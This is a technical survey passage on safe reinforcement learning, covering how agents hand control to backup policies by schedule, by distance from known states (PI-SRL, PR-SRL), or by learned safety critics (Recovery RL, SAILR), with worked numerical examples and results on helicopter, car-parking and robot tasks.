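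Uchendu and colleagues set the schedule by measuring how many steps the guide needs on average and dividing that number into stages. If the guide needs 100 steps and there are ten stages, each stage moves the handover ten steps earlier. The agent goes on to the next stage when its recent average performance is close to its best so far. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the effect as giving the learning policy easier starting states.

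An artificial task called a combination lock shows why this can help greatly. At every step one of two actions is right, a single wrong action ruins the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end. With 20 steps, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million episodes, and until then it has no reward to learn from. If a guide can bring it to the last step, it quickly learns the last action, then the second-to-last, and so on. Uchendu and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed then grows only polynomially with the length of the task, rather than exponentially.

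The proof assumes that the guide visits the states that the best policy visits, at the same steps and often enough, but it allows the guide to choose bad actions in those states. A backup policy chosen only for safety can easily violate this assumption. For example, the cart's braking policy never moves the cart from a standstill, so it never brings the learning policy to any other state.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze. Uchendu and colleagues trained the guide on recorded data with implicit Q-learning, then compared the staged handover with continued training by the same method. With 100,000 recorded steps in a medium-sized maze, the staged handover scored 81.5 on a normalised scale and continued training scored 15.7. With a million recorded steps, the scores were 93.1 and 92.4, so the guide mattered mostly when data were scarce. On a door-opening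 task with 100,000 recorded steps, however, the staged handover did worse than continued training, scoring 28.5 against 50.2.

The results were similar for a simulated robot arm that learned to grasp objects from camera images. With only 20 demonstrations, an established Q-learning method never learned to pick anything up, but the same method with a guide succeeded 91% of the time. When the arm had to pick up one particular object, the success rate was 29% without the guide and 54% with it.

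Uchendu and colleagues also tried choosing the handover step at random in each episode. The agent learned more slowly at first, but on the grasping tasks it ended up performing about as well as it did with the staged version. They conclude that most of the benefit may come from starting in good states rather than from the order in which the agent meets them.

This order is the wrong one for protection, because the guide acts first and, after handing over, cannot step in again until the next episode, even if the learning policy does badly. In a rocket landing, the learning policy would be in control at touchdown. Uchendu and colleagues warn that a poor guide could also cause harm on a robot, and that a guide that stands still in a maze would delay learning until the handovers are complete.

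### Picking the best action across stored policies

PRQ-Learning chooses a policy for a whole episode, but an agent can also compare its stored policies at every step. *Generalised policy improvement* does this with Q-values. The agent works out what each action would be worth in the new task if it took that action once and then followed stored policy A, or stored policy B, and so on. It takes the action with the highest value in the whole list:

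action = the a with the largest value of max(Q₁(s, a), …, Qₙ(s, a))

Suppose turning left is worth 5 under A and 2 under B, and turning right is worth 3 under A and 7 under B. The agent turns right because 7 is the highest value. At the next state it compares the values again and may prefer A's action, so it can combine parts of both policies. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that, if the Q-values are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy. If the backup is one of the stored policies, the agent's expected return is therefore at least as high as the backup's.

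The agent needs the stored policies' Q-values for the new task, preferably before it has tried the task. *Successor features* provide them when the tasks differ only in their rewards and each reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each policy, the agent stores how much of each feature it expects to collect. If a policy is expected to pick up two boxes and one bottle, and the new task gives a reward of 3 for each box and −1 for each bottle, the policy's expected return is 5. The agent can therefore act in a new task without practice. *Lever* (2026) studies a stricter case, where the agent has a fixed policy library and cannot collect new data.

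An average can hide a rare disaster. To make the comparison more cautious, Gimelfarb, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, replace the expected return with the *entropic utility*. For a return R, this is

utility = (1/β) × log(average of e^(βR)) ≈ average of R + (β/2) × variance of R

A negative β makes the agent cautious, and β = 0 gives the ordinary average. Suppose one route always returns 8, while another returns 11 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. The second route has the higher average (9), but its variance is 36. At β = −0.1 its approximate utility is 9 − 1.8 = 7.2, which is below the first route's 8, so the agent takes the first route.

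Gimelfarb and colleagues show that reusing cautious policies is not enough to keep an agent safe. In a small grid with two kinds of trap, they trained one cautious policy for a task in which both kinds carried a penalty and another for a task in which neither did. In the new task, only one kind carried a penalty. The agent took a dangerous route when it compared the policies by average return, even though each policy had been optimal for its own task. When it compared them by entropic utility instead, it combined them into a fairly safe route that neither policy would have taken alone.

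They also prove that, when the estimates contain errors, the combined policy can fall short of the best stored policy by at most twice the largest error times the number of steps remaining. This limit can still be large. With 100 steps remaining and errors of up to 0.1, it is 20.

In a larger test, an agent collected objects in four rooms, some of which contained traps that could end the episode. The agent faced 128 tasks in a row, each with new values for the objects. The cautious version earned less than the ordinary one because it avoided the rooms with traps. Its failures per task gradually fell, while the ordinary version's rose slightly. The cautious version earned far more than a cautious variant of PRQ-Learning and failed slightly less often. In tests on a simulated robot arm, making β more negative sharply reduced failures until about β = −4.

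Variance is still only a proxy for danger. Unexpectedly good results raise it as well as bad ones, and Gimelfarb and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not capture risk in the extreme tail of returns. Variance can also be zero when failure is certain. If the cart earns the most by accelerating straight into the wall, and does so every time, its return never varies, so there is no penalty however cautiously β is set.

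### Choosing which policy to improve

A team that trains policies on recorded data often has several candidates but limited time on the real machine to improve them. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) studies how to divide that time. Using it all on one policy risks picking a bad one, while dividing it equally may leave every policy half-trained.

Their agent improves one candidate for 4,000 steps, tests it for 1,000, and then decides which candidate to work on next. For each one it fits a straight line to the last few test results, extends the line a few rounds into the future, and calculates a margin of error. An *upper confidence bound* is the forecast plus some multiple of that margin. Bozkurt and colleagues pick the candidate that needs the smallest multiple to reach the best result so far:

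(best result so far − forecast) / margin of error

Suppose the best result so far is 80. Candidate A has a forecast of 70 and a margin of 5, so it needs a multiple of 2. Candidate B has a forecast of 60 but a margin of 20, so it needs a multiple of 1. The agent works on B because its multiple is smaller.

The method was tested on simulated mazes, robot arms and walking robots, with 16 candidate policies and a million steps of practice per task. A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches the best result any candidate could have reached with the same amount of practice. The method averaged 82.3. Using all the practice on one randomly chosen candidate averaged 64.3, and dividing it equally averaged 63.1. The best candidate without further practice averaged 28.6. The method did worst on a swimming robot and a four-legged one, where candidates could practise for a long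 time before showing any improvement, so the agent used up its steps trying them all.

The method has no safety constraint, and it favours candidates whose future performance is hard to predict. This is sensible when a bad episode only wastes time. On a machine that can break, the method could spend more time running the policy whose behaviour the engineers understand least. The tests also give a reason not to trust a policy as a backup just because it came from recorded data. In the mazes, the candidates averaged −13.3 before further practice, worse than acting at random.

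### Why a schedule or an average misses danger

With a schedule, the selection weight at a given step is the same whatever state the agent is in. Suppose an agent uses π-reuse on the cart, with the braking policy as the old policy. At the fifteenth step ψ is 0.49, so the agent brakes about half the time, both when the cart is 9 m from the wall and moving at 1 m/s, where it doesn't need to brake, and when it is 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, where it has to brake now.

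If the learning policy always holds its speed and there are no random actions, the second cart avoids the wall only if the braking policy acts at this half-second step and also at the next one, when ψ is 0.46. The probability of both is 0.49 × 0.46, or about 23%, so the cart hits the wall at least 77% of the time. The braking policy could have prevented all of these crashes. A slower decay would help, but it would also make the agent brake more often where there is no danger.

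A failure affects a policy's average return only after it has happened, and a rare failure may lower the average too little to change which policy is chosen. Suppose that an old policy never crashes and has an average return of 0.15. A new policy earns 0.30 in 99 episodes out of 100 and crashes in the other, for a return of −1, so its average is 0.287. After 500 episodes, PRQ-Learning would choose the new policy about 97% of the time, and would keep crashing roughly once every hundred episodes. It also chooses the policy before the episode begins, so the choice cannot depend on whether the agent gets into trouble. Generalised policy improvement does use the current state, but it will also choose an action that may lead to a crash if the expected reward is high enough.

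The agent can respond to danger in time only if the selection weight depends on its current state, as it does in PR-SRL, García and Fernández's adaptation of π-reuse.

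## Choosing by distance from known states

An agent can store the states it has visited and measure the distance from its current state to the nearest one. If that distance is below a fixed threshold, the agent can start from an action that worked nearby; otherwise, it hands control to the backup policy. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule in PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), an algorithm they first published in 2012. Their 2019 algorithm, PR-SRL, replaces the fixed threshold with a probability of using the backup that rises with distance.

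### The list of cases

In PI-SRL, the learning policy is a list of examples. Each example, or *case*, consists of a state, an action and an estimate V of the return from that state. When the agent enters a state s, it looks for the stored state c with the smallest Euclidean distance

d = √((s₁ − c₁)² + (s₂ − c₂)² + … + (sₙ − cₙ)²)

where the subscripts number the n variables that describe a state. If d is at most a threshold θ, the state is *known*, and the agent starts from the action in that case. Otherwise the state is *unknown*, and the backup acts. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between one state and the next while the backup is running, so a known state is within about one step's travel of a stored one.

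Suppose θ = 0.6 and the cart has stored a case at 6 m from the wall and 2 m/s, with the action "hold the speed". At 6.3 m and 2.4 m/s, d is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, so the state is known. At 6.3 m and 3 m/s, d is about 1.04, so the backup takes over and brakes.

PI-SRL fills the list by copying the backup. At first the list is empty, so every state is unknown and the backup chooses every action. The agent stores each of these states with the backup's action as a case, and can then act without the backup in nearby states. In a simulated car-parking task, the agent was using stored cases to choose nearly every action after 40 to 50 trials, and the car had not hit anything by then. When the list grows beyond a set size, the agent deletes the cases it has used least.

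Recording the backup's actions and replaying the one from the nearest recorded state is not always enough. García and Fernández tried this on a simulated helicopter with 100 recorded episodes, or 600,000 cases, and the copy kept crashing. Small errors in the copied actions added up until the helicopter was far from every recorded state, where the nearest state's action was no longer suitable. PI-SRL calls the backup in such states and stores its actions. With a limit of 49,735 cases, the resulting copy flew without crashing, though slightly worse than the backup.

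### Trying new actions and keeping the good ones

Once it has a safe copy, the agent tries to improve on it. In a known state, it adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the stored action, so about two thirds of the actions it tries are within σ of the stored one. In an unknown state, the backup acts without noise. García and Fernández call σ the risk parameter because a larger σ takes the agent into unknown states more often.

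After each episode, the agent updates its list as follows:

1. It compares the episode's total reward with the best total so far. If the episode was more than 5% worse, the agent ignores it and leaves the list unchanged.
2. For each known state in a good episode, it calculates δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state). If δ is positive, the action turned out better than expected, so the agent stores it in place of the old one and raises V by a fraction of δ.
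3. For each unknown state, it adds a new case with the backup's action and the return that followed.

In the helicopter task, the best total is negative. If it is −13,940, the agent updates the list only from episodes with totals above −14,637. A crash carries a large penalty, so episodes with crashes normally fall below this threshold and don't add bad actions to the list. But the agent doesn't learn from these episodes either, so the old action stays in the list and the agent can draw the same dangerous variation of it again.

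### How σ trades reward against failures

In the car-parking task, the agent must steer a car around an obstacle and into a garage at constant speed. The reward is up to 10 for parking, −1 for hitting a wall or the obstacle, and −0.1 for every other step. The backup policy takes the longer way around the obstacle without hitting anything and averages a total reward of 4.75 per trial. With σ = 0.0009, PI-SRL also had no collisions, but it did little better than the backup.

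With σ = 0.09, PI-SRL earned a total reward of 3,053.37 over 500 trials, or about 6.1 per trial, averaged over ten runs. It had an average of 78.8 collisions per run, so about one trial in six ended in a collision. The total reward includes a penalty of 1 for each collision, which would be far too low for a real car. With σ = 0.9, collisions increased and the reward fell.

The extra reward came from a shorter route. In one high-risk run, the agent was driving closer to the obstacle by trial 50. By trial 100 it had found a shorter way around the other side, and by trial 200 it had deleted the old route from its list, so the known states were now closer to the error states. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart, the known states moved further from the error states, because the agent earned most with the pole upright and the cart in the middle of its track. The agent failed 126 times in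 the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000. The danger of a given σ therefore depends on where the best rewards are, which the agent does not know beforehand.

Setting σ = 0 does not guarantee safety either. García and Fernández had PI-SRL copy the parking backup with random steering errors of standard deviation 0.1, then raised the standard deviation to 0.3 and turned exploration off (σ = 0). The car kept colliding because the steering errors took it outside the known states.

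The helicopter task comes from a 2009 reinforcement learning competition. The agent has to hover near a fixed point for 6,000 steps in wind, using twelve state variables and four controls. The penalty at each step grows with the square of the distance from the target. The competition software includes a safe controller, which García and Fernández used as the backup. Its total reward averaged −78,036 per episode.

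Over 5,000 episodes, PI-SRL with σ = 0.0009 never crashed the helicopter and averaged a reward of about −36,000, halving the backup's losses. With σ = 0.009 it averaged about −15,100 but crashed occasionally. Raising σ further caused more crashes without improving the reward. The program that had won the competition, which evolves neural networks from existing controllers, averaged about −14,300 and crashed considerably more often.

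### From a threshold to a probability

García and Fernández see a weakness in the fixed threshold. By the time a state counts as unknown, the helicopter may be past saving, and the backup can only postpone the crash. Nothing in PI-SRL ensures that the agent is still in a recoverable state when it crosses the border. PR-SRL (Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning) therefore makes the backup more likely to act as the border approaches. At each step, the backup acts with probability

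w = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = k × (d/θ − 1) + 1

This selection weight takes the place of ψ in π-reuse, which depended only on the number of steps. The formula describes a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The number k determines how steep it is:

| Distance d to the nearest stored state | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 | 0.00002 |
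| θ/2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| θ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.5θ | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 2θ | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.999 | over 0.999 |

When a state matches a stored one exactly (d = 0), the backup acts with probability 1/(1 + e^(k−1)), which is one half for k = 1. With k = 12, the rule is close to PI-SRL's fixed threshold.

The "+ 1" in the formula shifts the curve to the left by θ/k. Without it, the backup would act only half the time at d = θ. The manuscript that García and Fernández deposited in their university's archive prints the shift with the opposite sign, in both the definition and the algorithm. That sign would move the curve to the right and lower the backup's probability of acting at d = θ to 0.27. The formula above uses the left shift because their text describes a shift to the left, meant to reduce exploration in unknown states, and the shift did reduce it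 in their measurements.

PR-SRL also drops the separate copying stage. It starts with an empty list of cases, so the backup chooses every action in the first episode, and the agent starts exploring as soon as it has cases to vary. When García and Fernández removed the copying stage from PI-SRL, the agent received less reward at first but caught up later, and it crashed a similar number of times.

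As with π-reuse, drawing at random at every step can interrupt a recovery. If the cart has to brake at two steps in a row and d = θ at both, the backup acts both times with a probability of only 0.73² ≈ 0.53. This probability rises with the cart's distance from its known states, but being close to the wall does not raise it.

### Results with the helicopter and a simulated company

García and Fernández tested PR-SRL on the helicopter with σ = 0.009, a value at which PI-SRL had crashed. They did ten runs of 5,000 episodes for each value of k. The helicopter never crashed with k = 1, 3 or 6, but sometimes did with k = 12. The lowest values of k reduced the reward because the backup acted so often. With k = 6, the agent earned about as much reward as PI-SRL and the competition winner.

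The left shift greatly reduced exploration in unknown states. With k = 12 and no shift, the agent spent an average of 717.3 steps per episode in unknown states and explored during 122.31 of them. The shift reduced these exploratory steps to 46.55, but the backup acted more often in known states, for 739.36 steps per episode instead of 482.91. The backup therefore took about three extra steps in known states for each exploratory step avoided in unknown ones.

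Reduced exploration in unknown states, which García and Fernández credit for the absence of crashes, cannot be the whole explanation. PI-SRL never explores in unknown states, yet it crashed more often than PR-SRL with k = 6 and no shift, which does explore there. The backup's extra steps in known states probably help too, because they replace noisy actions with trusted ones before the helicopter reaches the border. These steps would look unnecessary if judged only by whether the state was known.

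The second test used SIMBA, a business simulator in which the agent runs a company against five hand-written competitors. At each of 52 steps, it looks at twelve figures, such as material costs, and sets ten others, such as the selling price and the advertising budget. The company goes bankrupt if it loses more than 10% of its net assets. In the earlier tests, PI-SRL avoided bankruptcy at values of σ up to 9. At σ = 90 it earned the most but went bankrupt a few times, and at σ = 900 it went bankrupt more often and earned less.

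PR-SRL was run ten times for each k, with 100 episodes per run. As in the helicopter task, there were no failures with k = 1, 3 or 6 and some with k = 12, and k = 6 earned about as much as PI-SRL. The company task has little in common with the helicopter task, so the repeated result is some evidence that k = 6 was not just a lucky choice for one task.

### How much fifty thousand episodes prove

With k = 6, the helicopter flew 50,000 episodes without a crash. If these episodes were independent and equally risky, the probability of a crash in each episode was below about 6 in 100,000, with 95% confidence. This follows from the rule of thumb that after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n.

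But episodes in a run are not independent, because they share the same list of cases. If the list develops well, thousands of episodes in a row may be safe for the same reason. The risk also changes as the agent learns. Only the ten runs are independent. If each run had a 26% chance of including at least one crash, all ten would be free of crashes about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the same confidence level, the results therefore cannot rule out a crash in roughly one training run out of four. The true figure may be much lower, but someone who plans to train a single helicopter once needs to know the risk per run.

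García and Fernández chose σ before these experiments, using the value that had earned PI-SRL the most reward in earlier runs. Simulated helicopters crashed in those earlier runs, so the new ones show that PR-SRL can be safe at a well-chosen σ, but not that an agent could find this σ safely.

### Learning from a backup that crashes

Both algorithms assume a safe backup, and García and Fernández tested what happens without one. They gave PI-SRL and PR-SRL (with k = 6) a poor helicopter controller that crashed occasionally, and then a very poor one that crashed constantly. Both algorithms still learned a nearly optimal policy with the poor controller, but ended up much worse with the very poor one. PR-SRL crashed in both cases, but far less often than PI-SRL and less often than the controllers on their own.

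In the earlier paper, García and Fernández varied the list PI-SRL started with. A list that occasionally crashed the helicopter, with an average total reward of −91,724, slowed the agent, but it still reached a nearly optimal policy. With a list that crashed the helicopter in almost every episode and averaged −108,548, the agent's performance remained mediocre. A nearly optimal list, which averaged −13,940, did not get worse, even with σ = 0.009.

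The 5% rule probably explains much of this, since a controller that crashes only now and then still provides many complete flights to learn from. But the rule only limits what the agent stores. Crashes were most frequent at the beginning, when PR-SRL relies on the backup for nearly everything. In the first episode, it is exactly as dangerous as its backup. A bad backup may therefore be good enough if only the final policy matters, but not if a crash during learning is unacceptable.

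### Unknown states and dangerous states

An unknown state can be harmless. A cart standing still 9 m from the wall is in no danger, even if it has never been there before. García and Fernández acknowledge this, but they call unknown states risky because the agent does not know what to do in them and a random action might lead to a crash. This caution causes some unnecessary interventions, which become rarer as the agent adds the harmless states to its list.

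The opposite mistake, counting an unsafe state as known, is more serious. Suppose the cart has stored a state 4.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, from which it can stop in 4 m. It then reaches a state 4.3 m from the wall at 4.4 m/s, where it needs 4.84 m to stop. The distance between the two states is 0.45, so with θ = 0.6 the new state counts as known, even though braking can no longer prevent a crash. The agent needs a smaller θ here than it does far from the wall, but θ is the same everywhere.

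PI-SRL's definitions exclude this problem by assuming that every error state is unknown and that the stored policy never leads from a known state to an error state. García and Fernández concede that failures are unavoidable if the known states extend up to the error states, because exploration will then often take the agent into an error state. They suggest adding a way to detect known states that can lead directly to failure, and adjusting σ according to how far away the danger is. The later paper likewise proposes a larger σ far from unknown states, but PR-SRL still uses one value throughout.

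### Distance when there are many variables

Measuring distance makes sense only if similar states call for similar actions and similar actions have similar effects. García and Fernández state both assumptions and warn that some tasks violate them. Euclidean distance also depends on the units. If the cart's position is measured in centimetres instead of metres, a 10 cm difference in position counts as much as a 10 m/s difference in speed.

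Irrelevant variables can also make familiar states look unfamiliar. Suppose engineers add ten sensor readings that have nothing to do with braking, and each typically differs by 0.2 between two visits to the same place. These differences alone produce a distance of √(10 × 0.04) ≈ 0.63. With θ = 0.6, the cart would hardly ever be in a known state, so the backup would be in control almost all the time. García and Fernández reply that they chose tasks in which Euclidean distance had already worked, and that other researchers have developed ways to learn a better measure. Some later methods use disagreement among several trained models instead of distance.

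The number of cases needed can also grow quickly with the number of variables. If the agent divides the range of each variable into ten parts, the cart's two variables give 100 combinations and the helicopter's twelve give a trillion. PI-SRL used fewer than 50,000 cases because a hovering helicopter stays close to one point. A task that takes the agent across its whole state space could need far more, and García and Fernández name the size of the list as a limit on their method.

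Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analyse a similar rule mathematically. Their agent faces T situations in a row, any of which could lead to irreparable harm. It can ask a mentor, who serves as the backup, what to do. They assume that copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance d raises the risk of catastrophe at that step by at most L × d, where L is a constant.

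This assumption is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks the mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps can, in the worst case, become almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In their proof, the right action changes between so many small regions that the agent cannot ask in all of them and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but together they make catastrophe nearly certain.

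The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. It then maintains a set of candidate policies and picks one at each step. If the mentor has not taken the proposed action in any sufficiently similar situation, the agent asks for help. Its total risk approaches the mentor's as T grows, and it asks less and less often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds shrink at these rates, where n is the number of dimensions:

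extra risk compared with the mentor: T^(−1/(2n+1))

share of steps at which the agent asks: T^(−1/(4n+2))

After a million steps in one dimension, these factors are 0.01 and 0.1. In twelve dimensions, they are about 0.58 and 0.76, so the guarantee improves far less. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent that stays in a small part of its state space may do much better.

In this model, the agent's score does not depend on whether the mentor would have reached better situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction and proves that the agent's average reward still approaches the mentor's. The bound on the average shortfall also depends on the number of dimensions, and halving it takes about 16 times as many steps in one dimension and 67 million times as many in twelve.

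Neither proof applies to PI-SRL or PR-SRL. In both proofs, the agent acts on its own only if the mentor has taken the same action in a similar situation, and it aims to do as well as the mentor. PI-SRL and PR-SRL try to do better than the backup, so they add noise to their actions and store ones that the backup never took. The assumption about copied actions does not limit the risk of these new ones.

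### Setting k and σ on a real machine

García and Fernández recognise that trying different settings could cause the failures that the right setting is meant to prevent. They can choose θ and the maximum number of cases by watching the backup, which is safe. For σ and k, they recommend starting with very cautious values, such as σ = 0.0000009 and k = 1. The user then raises k step by step to about 12. If the policy is still not good enough, the user multiplies σ by ten, returns k to 1 and starts again. The search ends as soon as the policy is good enough. In the helicopter task, for example, a user satisfied with k = 6 would have stopped before reaching k = 12, where the helicopter crashed.

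The user must therefore know what counts as good enough. In the helicopter test, the competition winner's score provided a target, but a new task may not have one. If the user keeps going in the hope of a better policy, the next setting can fail without warning, even after a series of safe ones. The search can also be long. With the four values of k from the experiments, a user who started at the recommended σ would try 18 other settings before reaching σ = 0.009 and k = 6, which would take 90,000 episodes at 5,000 per setting. The right σ also varies widely between tasks. PI-SRL's best setting was 0.00009 for balancing the pole and 90 for running the company.

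García and Fernández increased k in the recommended order but kept σ fixed, so they did not test the complete search. They say their guidelines cannot guarantee failure-free exploration in every case.

In *Teaching a humanoid robot to walk faster through Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Shafie (2020) also used PR-SRL on a real robot, a small humanoid called NAO, to improve its walk from a safe preset one. They report that the robot learned much faster and fell less often than with competing algorithms. Because the robot can get up after a fall, it is suitable for testing settings that would be too risky to try on a helicopter.

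## Choosing by a learned estimate of failure

A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates how likely the agent is to fail if it takes a particular action in its current state. The backup policy takes over when this estimate exceeds a threshold. A good critic can assign low risk to unfamiliar states that are harmless, whereas PR-SRL's distance rule treats every unfamiliar state as risky. Unlike Bastani's shield, a critic doesn't require a model of the machine. But it has to learn from examples of failure, and the agent will switch policies at the wrong time if the estimate is wrong.

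### Training the critic

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a safety critic using only a yes-or-no label for each state, such as whether a robot had fallen over. Engineers can usually recognise such a failure even if they can't list in advance all the situations that lead to it. Let c be 1 in an error state and 0 in any other. The risk of taking action a in state s is then

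risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γᵣ × average of risk(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent takes there, and γᵣ is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for rewards. In an error state the risk is 1 and the episode ends. In any other state, the risk is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by γᵣ. Information about a failure therefore spreads back to the steps that led to it, as information about rewards does in Q-learning.

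The cart is again 5 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s. If it holds its speed for one more step, it will be 3 m from the wall and will hit it two steps later, even if it then brakes. With γᵣ = 0.8, the correct risk is 0.8² = 0.64 for braking at 3 m and 0.8³ = 0.512 for holding the speed at 5 m.

If the critic has already learned the 0.64 but still gives a risk of 0.10 for holding the speed at 5 m, one update with a learning rate of 0.1 looks like this:

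target = 0 + 1 × 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512

new estimate = 0.10 + 0.1 × (0.512 − 0.10) ≈ 0.14

With a threshold of 0.3, the selection rule still lets the cart hold its speed, and the cart crashes. After seven such updates the estimate is about 0.31, so the backup policy brakes instead. The agent can repeat the update using one stored step, so it doesn't need seven crashes, but its data must include at least one.

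Srinivasan and colleagues get these examples by first training the critic where failures do little harm, such as in a simulator, on a slow-moving robot or from records of past accidents, before the agent moves on to the real task. During this first phase, the agent favours actions with risk estimates just below the threshold, because it learns the most from them about where the danger begins.

The estimate also depends on which policy acts after the first step. If the training data include runs from an early, nearly random policy, a safe action can look dangerous because of the risky actions that followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it has already filtered out risky actions.

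The agent draws several actions from the learning policy, discards those whose estimated risk is above the threshold and picks from the rest. If none are left, it takes the action with the lowest risk estimate, because it has no separate backup policy. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot first learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster walk, and about three times as often without the critic.

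The proof that the risk stays below the threshold assumes that the critic is exact and that its training data cover everything the agent meets later. It also assumes that every state other than an error state has a safe action, which is false for the cart when it is half a metre from the wall at 4 m/s.

### What the threshold measures

The discount makes the risk estimate lower than the actual probability of failure. If a crash is certain but n steps away, the estimate is γᵣⁿ. At γᵣ = 0.8, this is 0.33 for a crash five steps away and 0.26 for one six steps away, so only the first exceeds a threshold of 0.3.

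This may be too late for a machine that takes a long time to stop. Suppose the cart is on a longer track, 29 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. If it brakes now, it stops after 25 m. If it holds its speed for half a second, it will be 24 m from the wall and unable to stop in time. If it brakes from then on, it hits the wall nine steps after the original decision, so the risk is 0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13. A perfectly trained critic would therefore let the cart pass the last point at which the backup could stop it in time.

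A higher γᵣ gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γᵣ is too high, high risk estimates spread so widely that the agent can hardly tell safe states from dangerous ones. They tuned γᵣ and the threshold for each task, with γᵣ between 0.5 and 0.85 and thresholds between 0.05 and 0.35. At these settings, even a failure that is certain to happen triggers the backup only in the last two to eight steps before it, depending on the task.

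A lower threshold makes the agent more cautious. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the shortest route to the goal ran between two lava pits and random noise disturbed the agent's movements. The agent took the long way around at a threshold of 0.05 and went between the pits at 0.2. They recommend choosing the threshold and γᵣ during the first phase of training, since trying settings on the real task would be unsafe.

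### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues' 2020 algorithm, Recovery RL, adds a separate backup policy and trains it to minimise the critic's risk estimate. The learning policy is trained only to earn reward. The agent works as follows:

1. Before it starts the task, it trains the critic and the backup on recorded data that include failures.
2. At each step, the learning policy proposes an action. The agent carries it out if the risk estimate is at or below the threshold, and otherwise takes the backup's action.
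3. After each step, it uses the new data to update the learning policy and the critic. It also goes on training the backup.

The critic estimates the risk when the two policies act together under this rule. The agent trains two copies of the critic and uses the higher estimate to guard against underestimating the risk.

Thananjeyan and colleagues built two versions of the backup. In the first, a neural network directly outputs an action with a low risk estimate. In the second, the agent learns a model of the machine and searches for a sequence of actions with low total risk. The second version did much better on two tasks in which a simulated arm had to lift a block without toppling others. The researchers suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the critic.

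They collected most of the failure data by placing the agent at random and steering it into the nearest obstacle. For their physical robot, a surgical research arm, they recorded 6,000 steps, of which 649 were failures. Bumping into soft or cheap obstacles under supervision may be acceptable, but this method wouldn't be practical for a helicopter, which would have to crash to produce the data. In one block-lifting task, the agent did much worse without training on failure data beforehand, but only somewhat worse if the critic and backup stopped learning after that initial training. A thousand recorded steps were enough for good results.

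Recovery RL was tested on six simulated tasks and on the surgical arm, which used camera images to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. The score was

(successes + 1) / (failures + 1)

counted over the whole of training. In simulation, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the best of five earlier methods. On the physical arm it scored about three times as high as the next best method, with three runs per method. Four of the five earlier methods used the same pre-trained critic, so much of the improvement probably came from giving the backup its own policy.

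The score does not measure how often the agent fails. Nine successes without a failure give a score of 10, and so do 99 successes with nine failures.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when failures happened. In a simulated maze and in the block-lifting task without a moving obstacle, the backup was already acting in 83% to 98% of failures. The critic had predicted the danger, but either too late or in a situation the backup couldn't handle. On the physical arm, the backup was not acting in any of the failures, so improving the backup without improving the critic would not have prevented them.

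### SAILR: comparing the proposal with the backup

A fixed threshold can bring in the backup where it has nothing better to offer. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, therefore compare the two policies' actions. Their algorithm, SAILR, intervenes only if

risk of the proposed action − risk of the backup's action > η

where both risks assume that the backup acts from the next step onwards, and η is a number chosen by the designer. The difference on the left is called an *advantage*, although here a positive value means that the proposed action is worse. The two rules can disagree in both directions:

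| Risk of proposed action | Risk of backup's action | Fixed threshold of 0.3 | SAILR with η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | allows the proposal | intervenes |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | intervenes | allows the proposal |

In the second row, the backup would hardly reduce the risk, so the agent may as well explore. This makes sense if all failures are equally bad. But suppose the cart is 3 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. It will hit the wall during the second step whether it brakes now or waits one step, so the two risks are equal and SAILR lets it wait. If it waits, it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s, compared with 2 m/s if it brakes now.

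SAILR also changes the learning policy's training data. When the backup takes over, the real machine keeps running, but SAILR records the episode as ending there with a reward of −1 (ordinary rewards are between 0 and 1). This trains the learning policy to avoid actions that trigger the backup, so that it can eventually run without the backup. That is useful if the backup depends on something available only during training, such as a slow planner. SAILR works with standard reinforcement learning algorithms and needs only risk estimates, whereas Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, relies on the worst case of a learned model.

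Wagener and colleagues prove that during training, however bad the learning policy is,

risk from the start ≤ estimated risk of the backup + (η + e) / (1 − γ)

where e allows for errors in the critic. The reason is that each step can add at most η + e to the risk, and the discounted sum of these additions is (η + e)/(1 − γ). With an exact critic and η = 0, the agent is at least as safe as the backup. The backup has to be safe only from the starting state, and may be useless in states that the agent rarely reaches.

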